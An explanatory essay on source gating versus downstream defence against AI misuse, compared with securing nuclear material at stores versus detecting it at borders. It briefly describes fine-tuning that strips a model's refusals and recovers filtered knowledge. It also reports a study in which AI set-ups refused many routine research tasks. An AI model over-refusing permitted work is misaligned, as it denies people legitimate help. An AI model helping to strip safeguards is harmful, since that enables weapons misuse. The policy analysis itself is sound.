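# Controlling access to AI model weights or defending against misuse downstream: how far the nuclear comparison holds

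## Where AI misuse can be stopped

An AI model that helps chemists find drugs or programmers find bugs can also help someone make a poison or break into a network. Governments and AI companies try to prevent such misuse in two ways. Source gating uses security, limited access or law to keep a model, or the use of it, from people who might misuse it. Downstream defence stops or limits the harm after someone has obtained the AI capability. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make a dangerous sequence, or a software maker can patch a flaw before anyone exploits it. Nuclear security planners faced a similar choice, and have long held that it is better to guard uranium and plutonium in storage than to search for them after a theft. Whether the same holds for AI depends on what an AI model physically is and what else a person needs to do harm with it.

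### Weights, and who holds them

For practical purposes, a modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The developer's computers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the numbers until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey guided by more than 100 experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it.

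With a hosted model, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a partner. Users type into a chat window, or send requests from their own software through an interface known as an API, and get answers back without access to the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. The same survey lists seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to releases that include the training code and data. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is imprecise because most of them come without the code and data.

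According to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer see how people use the model or cut anyone off, and users can customise it in ways the developer never intended. Because users can run the model on their own machines, a hospital can use it without sending patient records to an outside company, but people who misuse it get the same privacy. Release is also permanent. A hosting site can deter casual users by taking a file down, but this doesn't remove existing copies. The company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

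Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers use to keep a model from helping with harm. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, which builds the refusals into its weights. The filters and monitoring run alongside the model on the server, where they check questions and answers and log what customers do. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring, and can usually remove the refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, at a small fraction of the original cost. Most people who do it want something harmless, such as better performance in a minority language or in legal drafting.

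Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on such viruses and recovered a modest ability in the excluded area. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) take this as proof that filtering is insufficient by itself. Filtering may still be the best option for an open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which it resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though possibly with some loss of useful abilities.

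### The misuse chain

Having a model is one step towards doing harm with it. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the full sequence of steps the misuse chain and divide it into three stages at which society can intervene. Society can modify capabilities, by changing which models exist, who can use them, or who can obtain the other things a misuse requires, such as chemicals or authentic-looking social media accounts. It can mitigate harm while the misuse is under way, as when a mail filter catches a fraudulent message. Or it can respond afterwards, by punishing the culprit, compensating victims or changing the rules. For example, in 2019 a Harvard student sent the state of Idaho 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, during a consultation on Medicaid. Officials took the comments seriously until the student confessed, and the federal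 government's comment portal later added checks against automated submissions, partly in response.

Anderljung and Hazell lean towards intervening later rather than at the earliest stage for most misuses, because people who intervene later know more. A question about the most effective ways to attack a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the developer often cannot tell which. An early restriction will therefore nearly always hinder some good uses, and it may reduce good use more than bad, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse-use tradeoff.

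They break the tradeoff into two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use, each total being the number of cases times the average effect of one. The targetedness ratio compares how hard an intervention hits misuse with how hard it hits use. (Their verbal definition of targetedness has the fraction upside down; their equation, and the argument they build on it, put misuse on top.) In terms of overall effects, the product of the two comes to this:

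harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = (harm from misuse ÷ value of use) × (share of harm prevented ÷ share of value lost)

A product above 1 means a net gain, before the cost of running the measure. In an invented example, a model does 100 units of good and 20 units of harm a year. Withdrawing the model removes all of both, so the product is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and society gives up five units of benefit for each unit of harm it avoids. A filter that prevents 60% of the harm and spoils 5% of the good scores 0.2 × 12 = 2.4.

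It is hard to restrict AI misuse in biology without also blocking legitimate work. The great majority of AI use there is legitimate, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio points out in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, so even a low rate of false alarms affects many scientists. Wintermute et al. (2026) gave 16 AI set-ups 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard. The set-ups refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, so their restrictions hindered honest users at least as much as attackers. The hazards were deliberately well hidden, though, and a crude request for a weapon should be easier to catch.

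Anderljung and Hazell do think early restrictions can be justified when later interventions work poorly, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects beneficial uses. Their example of poor later options is nuclear weapons. Missile defence is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to keep the capability from spreading at all. They apply the same reasoning to toxins, with more mixed results. Using a 2015 laptop, two researchers reversed the safety objective of a drug-discovery model and within hours had a list of more than 40,000 candidate toxins. Anderljung and Hazell favour limiting access to such models. But the researchers had built theirs from public data and software, so there were no private weights to guard, and Anderljung and Hazell expect controls on chemical synthesis to matter more.

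### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

That case illustrates a wider worry about relying on restrictions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as more developers become able to build it. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper distinguishes capability-modifying measures, which change which AI systems developers build and how those systems spread, from adaptive measures, which take the spread as given and reduce the damage. It compares them to cutting emissions and adjusting to a warmer climate in climate policy.

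Their chain has five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Adaptive measures come before each of the last three. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less worthwhile to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage from an attempt that has succeeded. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal designs. Keeping the staff's names and addresses hard to find is avoidance. Training staff to recognise such emails is defence, and so is letting very few of them open the designs. Planting false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief sells, is remedy. Criminal penalties count as avoidance, even though a court imposes them last, because the threat deters people who have not yet acted. Anderljung and Hazell classify them as response instead.

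Bernardi and colleagues want both to control access to models and to defend against misuse downstream, and one of their recommendations combines the two. If a company releases a model in stages, to a few users first and the public later, everyone else has time to adapt, so restricting access can help even if it is temporary.

### A biological attack, step by step

A person with little laboratory training who wants AI help with a biological attack needs a capable model. Weight security and limited access both make one harder to get. Weight security prevents a thief from copying a hosted model's weights and running or passing on a version without safeguards, while limited access controls who may use the hosted version. In May 2026 OpenAI widened access to its model GPT-Rosalind, but only for vetted developers and US government partners, under a programme it describes in *Strengthening societal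 resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for the users of biological AI tools, with monitoring of what they do and consequences for misuse or negligent oversight. None of these measures stops the attacker if an open-weight model is good enough for the attack.

Once the person starts asking questions, the provider of a hosted model may block the answers with filters. It may also detect a worrying pattern across many requests and close the account. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using its model Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (discussed in Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*).

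Researchers disagree about how much a model's answers would help a novice. Chan and colleagues review a randomised trial with 153 participants, in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks, although they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, novices with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone. Critics of the laboratory trials argue that hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than people think, and the models in the 153-person trial are now old. On the evidence so far, AI helps more with the digital part of the work than with the physical part, which is some reason to look closely at the step from digital to physical work.

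Misuse of AI to make a biological weapon can often be stopped when the attacker buys DNA, because a synthesis company or a machine has to turn the design into a molecule. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Screening applies to any order that goes through the supplier, whether the advice behind it came from a hosted model, a stolen one or a textbook. If an attacker gets past screening and produces and releases a pathogen, the remaining defenses are public health measures such as early outbreak detection, contact tracing and vaccine stockpiles.

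By the definitions in the two papers, the measures sort as follows.

| Measure | What it blocks or limits | Anderljung and Hazell | Bernardi and colleagues | Depends on private weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Theft of the model file | Modify capabilities | Capability-modifying | It keeps them private |
| Limited access | Use by people without approval | Modify capabilities | Capability-modifying | Yes |
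| Provider's misuse detection | Continued use after warning signs | Modify capabilities | Capability-modifying | Yes |
| DNA synthesis screening | Purchase of dangerous DNA | Modify capabilities (non-AI) | Adaptive: avoidance | No |
| Vaccine stockpiles | Illness and death after release | Mitigate harm | Adaptive: remedy | No |

Some measures on this list are both source gating and downstream defence. A provider's misuse detection is downstream in that it acts when a person already has the capability and is using it, but it works only while the provider controls the weights. Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential layer of protection because monitoring, revoking access and screening outputs all depend on the developer still running the model. The benefits of weight security therefore include the detection it makes possible as well as the thefts it prevents. They do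 not include DNA screening, which keeps working after a model's weights are public. DNA screening also fits both categories. It is downstream of the AI model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it under societal resilience, but it is source gating for the pathogen because it controls access to the material needed to make one.

### The next unit of effort

Few people in this debate would rely on one layer of defence alone. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports on nine measures that the research organisation RAND proposed in August 2026, from managing access to information to deterring attackers. RAND's analysts found that different attackers call for different measures. *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) reports that cutting off information and materials may block a lone person with little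 training, whereas a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Each layer requires money and skilled staff, however, and Owens notes that restricting what is public can slow science.

Suppose half of all misuse attempts get past the controls on AI models, and a fifth of those also get past DNA screening. One attempt in ten then gets past both. Halving either figure would halve the total, so money is better spent on whichever is cheaper to halve. Now suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears. Controls and misuse detection on hosted models no longer stop anyone who can run it, however much is spent on them. One in five of these attackers' attempts gets through, and only better DNA screening can lower that figure. The true figures are unknown, and real layers are less independent than this, because someone skilled enough to defeat one is more likely to defeat the next. But governments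 and developers still have to decide where more effort would reduce harm most, given the protections already in place and the models already public.

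## Nuclear material: guarding the store or searching the border

The United States faced a choice of this kind when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Soviet forces and institutes held an estimated 30,000 nuclear weapons and more than 600 tonnes of weapons-grade material, and American officials feared that some of it would end up with terrorists or hostile states. Every nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. According to Phippen (2022), in *Countering nuclear smuggling*, the United States and its allies helped Russia and other countries secure the sites where they kept this material, and from 1998 they also placed radiation detectors at borders to catch anything that got out.

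### Locking up and counting

In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their nuclear weapons, they could lose as many as 250. About 22,000 tactical weapons were spread across 14 of the 15 successor states. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar got Congress to fund the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which helped Russia bring the tactical weapons back to its own territory. Allison (2018) reports in *Nuclear Terrorism* that 25 years later nobody had found a loose weapon.

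Uranium and plutonium were harder to control than finished weapons because many sites held them and some of their guards were poor enough to be tempted by a buyer. In August 1994 police at Munich airport seized a suitcase from Moscow containing 363 grams of weapons-grade plutonium. A few months later Prague police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a group that included a former employee of a Russian nuclear institute. American Scientist's *Detecting Illicit Nuclear Materials* (2005) counts these among 18 incidents of smuggling weapons-grade material that states reported to the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1993 and 2004.

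The American programme for the sites went by the name Material Protection, Control and Accounting. Protection means fences, guards and alarms, and control means rules about who may handle the material. Accounting means keeping a measured inventory, so that a theft shows up as a gap between what the books say and what is in the store:

unexplained loss = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

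Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 20 and ships out 30, so it should hold 90. If the staff weigh the stock and find 88, they have to work out whether the missing two kilograms were stolen or measured wrongly. This method depends on knowing the opening stock. Soviet managers kept good track of their weapons, but their records of uranium and plutonium were so uncertain that it was often impossible to tell whether anything was missing. The programme therefore had to establish how much material there was as well as lock it up.

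### A second line at the border

The border programme, Second Line of Defense, belonged to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department. Its main tool was the radiation portal monitor, which has two large detectors, one on each side of a traffic lane. If a vehicle between them gives off more radiation than a set threshold, an alarm sounds and officers search the vehicle with handheld instruments. The programme first concentrated on exits from the former Soviet Union, including 39 sites in Russia. The Russian customs ministry credited this equipment with uncovering some 200 attempts to smuggle nuclear or radiological material in 2004. Radiological material gives off radiation, but most of it cannot fuel a nuclear explosion. The worry is that someone will scatter it with ordinary explosives in a dirty bomb.

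US funding to counter nuclear smuggling grew quickly after the attacks of September 2001. According to *Combating nuclear smuggling*, a 2019 article on radiation detection at seaports, the United States spent about $86 million on this work abroad between 1992 and 2001, and appropriated more than $700 million for it between 2001 and 2005. The government also installed 1,300 radiation detectors at American ports after 2001, by Allison's count. In April 2005 Oakland became the first US port to pass every container arriving from overseas through a radiation portal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Nuclear Detection Architecture* cites an official count of 72 federal programmes that contributed wholly or partly to detection in fiscal 2006, with total funding of more than $2.2 billion.

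In 2003 the NNSA extended the border programme to large foreign seaports, under the name Megaports. It paid for the detectors, trained local customs officers and maintained the equipment for about three years before handing it over. *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, puts spending at about $850 million by December 2011. By August 2012 the NNSA had finished work at 42 of a planned 100 ports, and its officials expected the rest of the plan to cost $1.26 billion.

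By then, 13 of the host countries had reported about 155 interdictions of radiological material, meaning that officers found and seized it while someone was moving it. The examples customs officers gave GAO were improperly discarded medical isotopes, contaminated scrap metal, and 15 containers from Japan contaminated by the 2011 Fukushima accident. Stopping such material is good for public health, but it is weak evidence of whether a port would stop stolen plutonium. Before 2001, most interdictions of nuclear material had come from police investigations.

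### Why detectors miss fissile material

Physicists knew early on that this kind of search would be hard. At a closed Senate hearing in 1946, senators asked Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, how to detect a bomb that Soviet agents had smuggled into New York. He said they would need a screwdriver to open every crate. A government study from the 1950s, still classified and known as the Screwdriver Report, concluded that detectors would work only at fairly short range and that shielding could defeat passive detectors, which only pick up radiation the material itself emits.

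Highly enriched uranium and weapons-grade plutonium are much less radioactive than the substances that might go into a dirty bomb, and enough for a nuclear weapon would fit in a briefcase. Many harmless goods, such as bananas, cat litter and ceramic tiles, are also slightly radioactive. About 7 million containers were reaching US seaports each year (GAO, 2005), and trade would stop if officers opened them all. If the NNSA made the detectors more sensitive, they would produce more false alarms, and each alarm takes up an officer's time.

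Many ports dealt with this by ignoring most of the alarms. At one port GAO visited, the portals raised about 200 alarms a day. Officers took two or three containers aside for a closer scan and judged the rest by their shipping papers. A senior official at a global terminal operator told GAO that exporters can very easily lie on those papers. US rules, by contrast, required a second scan after every alarm at an American port. Panama's four Megaports scanned less than 1% of their container traffic, and terminal operators at two of them refused to scan more because they saw no economic benefit. The United States had little say over how other countries used the equipment it gave them.

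In its fiscal 2013 budget, the Obama administration proposed cutting Megaports by 85%, from $132.7 million to $19.6 million. Budget officials told GAO that the most important ports already had detectors and that terrorists could go around them. They also said that the programme measured its progress mainly by how many ports it had equipped, not by how likely it was to catch a smuggler. They wanted to protect the programmes that directly secure or remove material.

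A review led by the White House reached a similar conclusion in 2013. In an interview reproduced in Nextgov's *To Counter Nuclear Smuggling, Officials Look to Mobile Detection Technology*, the NNSA's Anne Harrington said that the reviewers had identified a point of diminishing returns. Screening at a port that mostly moves Indian goods on to Australia, for example, did less for US security than screening at one that sends 30% of its outbound cargo to the United States. The NNSA dropped its target of 100 ports and shifted its emphasis from fixed portals to mobile detectors. It continued to work on border security, and *Combating nuclear smuggling* puts spending from 2011 to 2015 at a further $1 billion across 59 partner countries.

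### The case for the source

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, makes the fullest argument for giving priority to securing nuclear material where it is stored. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, says the great advantage of this approach is "the certainty of location". Once the material has left the building it could be anywhere, and he roughly estimates that finding it becomes a thousand times harder. He compares searching for it at the US border to a football team defending a goal line that is thousands of kilometres long and that millions of people cross legitimately every year. Security at storage sites also had plenty of room for improvement. Some research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium had a night watchman and a chain-link fence. After one theft in Russia, a military prosecutor concluded that "potatoes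 were guarded better". Bunn and Wier (2005), in *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, therefore called for a fast global effort to lock down every nuclear weapon and every kilogram of fissile material.

This argument depends on four premises:

1. The sources are few. A limited number of sites hold fissile material, and their owners know where those sites are.
2. New material is hard to make. A terrorist group that cannot steal or buy it cannot produce its own, because enrichment is industrial work.
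3. A stolen amount is finite, and its absence can show up in an inventory.
4. Interdiction is unreliable, so a government cannot count on recovering what it failed to guard.

Governments can reduce the number of sources. Allison reports that 52 states had weapons-usable material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 by 2016. After 2004, operators shut down more than 50 civilian research reactors or converted them to uranium that can't be used in a weapon. In 2010 Ukraine still had enough material for 15 bombs, at sites that included Sevastopol in Crimea. It had given up all of this material by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. Guards could not have offered the same assurance, because an empty site has nothing to steal even if the government collapses.

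Guarding the source, however, depends on the cooperation of whoever owns it. The United States and Russia, which hold about 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, suspended most of their joint work on securing Russian material after Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine. Allison also points out that India and Pakistan were making more fissile material, and that Japan, which already had enough plutonium for 1,300 weapons, planned to add to it.

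Terrorist groups would find it hard to make new nuclear material, but a determined state can do it. North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests by the end of 2017, and it helped Syria build a plutonium-producing reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Better security at Russian stores does not address a state that makes its own material and might sell it. Bunn thinks states are very unlikely to give terrorists a weapon or material, because investigators could trace it back and the retaliation would destroy the government responsible. Allison takes the danger more seriously, because North Korea received concessions from Washington less than a year after the reactor in Syria came to light.

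Bunn thinks a site with material for a thousand bombs is only slightly more dangerous than one with material for ten, because a thief can take only what he can carry. If the police recover the material, he has nothing, whereas someone who has copied a file may still have other copies. The assumption that sites can keep track of their material is weaker. Soviet records were poor, and Bunn warns that an insider at a plant that processes large amounts could take a little at a time without anyone noticing. He also thinks that some material stolen in the 1990s may still be in private hands, and better security at the sites can't recover it.

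The case for guarding nuclear material at its source is hard to test against experience, because no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon. In his 2004 book, also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison put the chance of an attack within ten years at slightly better than even. He bet colleagues $51 against $49 that it would happen, and lost. In 2018 he gave at least the same odds for the period to the end of 2024, which also passed without an attack. If the chance had been 51% each time, both periods would still pass without an attack about one time in four. The absence of attacks therefore does not refute his estimates, nor does it show that securing the material prevented any. The case for guarding it at the source has to rest on how theft and smuggling work.

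### The arithmetic of theft and interdiction

Bunn tries to quantify this with an example in which two capable terrorist groups each have a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or material. An attempt may be a break-in, a theft by an insider, a purchase on the black market or an approach to a state, and overall one in five succeeds. The group then has a 40% chance of ending up with a working bomb and, if it does, a 70% chance of delivering it. Each attempt has a 5.6% chance of ending in an explosion (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7), and the chance of at least one explosion over ten years is 29%. Bunn offers these figures only as one plausible set, and says that informed estimates of the ten-year risk ran from 1% to 50%.

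He then uses the model to compare policies. If better security halves the success rate of break-ins and insider thefts, cuts that of black-market purchases by 40%, and deters a fifth of all attempts, the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 14%. Bunn reports that a counterterrorism campaign that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed would reduce the risk to 9.4%. But he mistakenly applied the 40% cut to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% risk per attempt. With his own inputs, the correct figure is about 15%, so the two policies reduce the risk by almost the same amount. This fits his recommendation to do both.

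A simpler formula compares the store with the border. Let n be the number of theft attempts, a the chance that an attempt gets material out of the store, and d the chance that someone intercepts it afterwards. Then

expected successes = n × a × (1 − d)

A success here means that thieves steal the material and avoid interdiction; they would still have to build a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of theft, and that stolen material has a 30% chance of being interdicted. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.7. Halving the chance of theft to 5% reduces this to 0.35. Achieving the same reduction at the border would require raising the chance of interdiction from 30% to 65%, so that 35% of stolen material gets through instead of 70%.

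The formula does not favour guarding the store over searching the border. As with model controls and DNA screening, the money should go wherever halving the risk costs less. Bunn argues that a is cheaper to halve, because a fence, an alarm and an honest inventory at a badly guarded reactor are modest expenses. US budget officials, meanwhile, concluded that expanding Megaports further could not be shown to do much to keep nuclear material out of the country. The formula also treats n as fixed, though Bunn expects groups to make fewer attempts when their chances look poor, which is a benefit of both kinds of defence.

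### Smugglers choose their routes

A single figure of 30% for d is too simple, because d varies by route. Suppose there are three roads out of a country, and officers catch 60% of smugglers on the first, 30% on the second and none on the third. If smugglers spread themselves evenly across the three, the average is 30% and the expected number of successes is 0.7, as before. If they know which road has no detectors, they all take it, so d falls to zero and the expected number of successes rises to 1. Raising the catch rate on the first road from 60% to 90% would increase the average to 40% but would not stop any of these smugglers. When smugglers are well informed, d moves towards the rate on the weakest route, so money spent on any other route is wasted.

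Coogan, Marianno and Charlton (2019), in *A strategic analysis of stationary radiation portal monitors and mobile detection systems*, simulated this on a map loosely based on a state's roads. The simulated smuggler knows where every portal is and how well it works, and picks the best route across the whole network. Each portal detects 98% of what passes through it. Coogan and colleagues began with eight unmonitored crossings and closed them one at a time.

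| Unmonitored crossings left | Smuggler's success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 100% |
| 3 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 98.7% |
| 1 | 97.2% |
| 0 | 1.9% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from installing the last portal. Coogan and colleagues do not think any state can cover every route across a real border, because smugglers will always have some that it does not know about, such as the tunnels that drug traffickers have dug into the United States. The smuggler in the simulation is about as well informed as possible, so the results show the worst case for fixed detectors rather than the likely one.

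Hidden detectors did better. When Coogan and colleagues put a single detector in an ordinary-looking vehicle on the main roads inside the border, the smuggler's success rate fell to 80% on average, because he could no longer plan around it. With three vehicles it fell to 49%. These figures assume that a detector in a van works as well as a fixed portal. If it is only a tenth as efficient, one vehicle leaves the smuggler with a 98% chance of success. The study also leaves out costs, so it doesn't show how much the vans reduce smuggling per dollar. But it suggests that interdiction is unreliable partly because the detectors are in plain view, and it supports the NNSA's move towards mobile equipment in 2013.

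Thieves can also choose their targets. Bunn expects them to go for the sites with the weakest security, so a moves towards the figure for the worst-guarded store, just as d moves towards the figure for the worst-guarded road. A well-protected American laboratory does little good if a reactor elsewhere has only the watchman and the fence. The source is more promising because someone can list the stores, work through them from the worst-guarded upwards, and empty some altogether, whereas nobody can list every way across a border.

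### The case for layers

Michael Levi, a physicist by training who has worked on nuclear terrorism at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, objects to relying so heavily on any one defence. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of Levi's 2007 book *On Nuclear Terrorism*, describes his approach as treating defence as an integrated system with many layers, including site security. Site security will sometimes fail. Laboratories and reactors use much of the world's fissile material in their daily work, so it cannot stay locked in a vault, and the people who handle it legitimately are best placed to steal it.

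A plot also has to succeed at every stage, which gives defenders several chances to stop it. Suppose a group has to recruit scientists, obtain material, buy other components and get a bomb across a border, and has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If modest measures cut each chance to 60%, the total falls to about 13%. The Congressional Research Service adds that a group forced to take extra steps to avoid detectors may expose itself to ordinary police work.

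Layers can also strengthen each other. Guards who cannot stop a theft may still raise the alarm, and staff who take inventory daily can report a loss to the police sooner than staff who take it yearly. Customs officers who know what is missing, and since when, can search much harder for a few days than they could all year round. In the formula, money spent at the store then raises d as well as lowering a. This supports both using layers and protecting the source, since border searches benefit most when staff at the store notice losses.

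Bunn and Levi disagree less than these two arguments suggest. Bunn wants to keep detectors at important crossings, and suggests that police pose as buyers and sellers so that real ones never know whom to trust. Levi wants better security at the sites. They differ mainly over which smuggler to plan for. Border detectors add almost nothing against a smuggler who knows about every portal, but they may add a good deal against one who panics, talks too much or picks the wrong road. The known cases of stolen uranium and plutonium mostly seem to involve the second kind, and as far as Bunn can tell, none had a real buyer. But he acknowledges that competent thieves with real customers may be the ones nobody has caught.

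The value of searching a border also depends on what people are smuggling. Levi (2003) judged border control and emergency response far more valuable against radiological terrorism than against nuclear terrorism. Hospitals, oil companies and builders around the world use radioactive sources, so there are far too many stores to guard like plutonium vaults. The strong radiation that makes these sources dangerous also makes them easier to detect. Two of the four premises are therefore much weaker for a dirty bomb, and a radiation portal at a port is a better investment against one than against a nuclear bomb.

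The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), an assessment of US strategy by the country's leading scientific advisers, favors layered defenses. It says that arms control and better safeguards have left terrorists fewer opportunities, but that detection is necessary because those safeguards may fail. It also says that detection achieves little so far. Customs officers typically inspect about 3% of the containers that arrive at US ports, and portals without imaging equipment beside them cannot detect shielded material. A 2007 law requires every container bound for the United States to be scanned before it is loaded, but successive homeland security secretaries have waived the requirement every two years. The National Academies recommend more imaging, with AI to help read the images, and closer work with shipping companies. They also found that the United States still looks for nuclear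 material almost exclusively at official ports of entry, although criminals and terrorist groups move other goods across the border elsewhere.

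## The proposal to guard AI like fissile material, and its critics

People who write about AI policy now compare AI to nuclear weapons more than to anything else, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). Many of the comparisons are about a race. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead uses the comparison to argue that states should keep dangerous AI from terrorists, as they already do with uranium, chemical weapon ingredients and pathogens. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

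Much of their paper is about how rival states might deter each other from racing to build AI far beyond human ability. The nonproliferation part is about terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call rogue actors. They consider these actors too unpredictable to deter, so states have to limit what the actors are able to do.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

Their first measure, compute security, would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers, and buyers would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, aided by tamper-evident cameras like those used in nuclear verification. This applies the material accounting of the Soviet stores to chips. A chip can also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by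 timing signals from several known landmarks, and its built-in software can shut it down if it has left the permitted country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

Information security protects the weights and the research behind them. The comparison here is with nuclear weapon designs and recipes for biological weapons, which governments protect by vetting and monitoring the people who know them. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to let fewer employees handle the weights, and governments to help with background checks and intelligence about hackers. They aim to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders who believe AI should be free for all, but not the best foreign spy agencies. Keeping those agencies out could take years and would drive away many of the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most US AI companies.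 They think a rival superpower stealing a model may be much less dangerous than a developer publishing one that can help build weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists could then download it. They therefore draw on the Biological Weapons Convention to propose an international ban on open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist.

The remaining measure is safeguards, which Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security. They compare these to the customer screening done by DNA companies, and to systems in chemical plants that automatically neutralise a hazardous substance if someone removes it without permission. A virologist who proved her identity and need could get answers that the model would refuse to give an anonymous user. The government would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly liable if someone used its model to cause great harm.

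Chips resemble fissile material more closely than anything else these measures protect. Few companies can make them, a terrorist group cannot make its own, and an inspector can count them. Weights are a poor match because an inventory can't reveal that someone has copied them. But unlike the uranium in a bomb, the chips used to train a model don't become part of it, so anyone who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Controls on chips therefore do more to limit who can train a leading model than who can use one that already exists.

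### Attackers' advantages

Hendrycks and colleagues base the decision to restrict a technology on whether it helps attackers or defenders more and on how much harm it could do. They would let a technology that favors defenders spread freely. If it favors attackers but can do only local harm, they consider restriction debatable. They would restrict technologies that favor attackers and whose harm can grow into a catastrophe, and they include AI that is expert in biology or in hacking infrastructure.

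Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo as an example of what a small group can do. The Japanese cult had limited expertise, but in 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could use AI to make a pathogen, which would spread by itself while scientists were still looking for a treatment. Infrastructure is vulnerable because of what they call patch lag. The operators of a power grid or waterworks may leave a known software flaw open for years, because the system cannot stop running or because the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one such flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

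Much of the technology industry disagrees that openness favours attackers. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because those models can be breached or misused too.

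In a statement for Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, Dario Amodei replied that wide access may well help attackers more than defenders. He worries most about biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even if all went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid vaccines. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and many of the signatories sell chips, computing or products that open models make more valuable. The letter's best evidence comes from software, where a program's owner can use the same tool as the attacker to find and fix a flaw first, but nobody can fix a population's immune systems that way.

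### Toner's reply: the same ability gets cheaper

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society cannot currently stop them reliably. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

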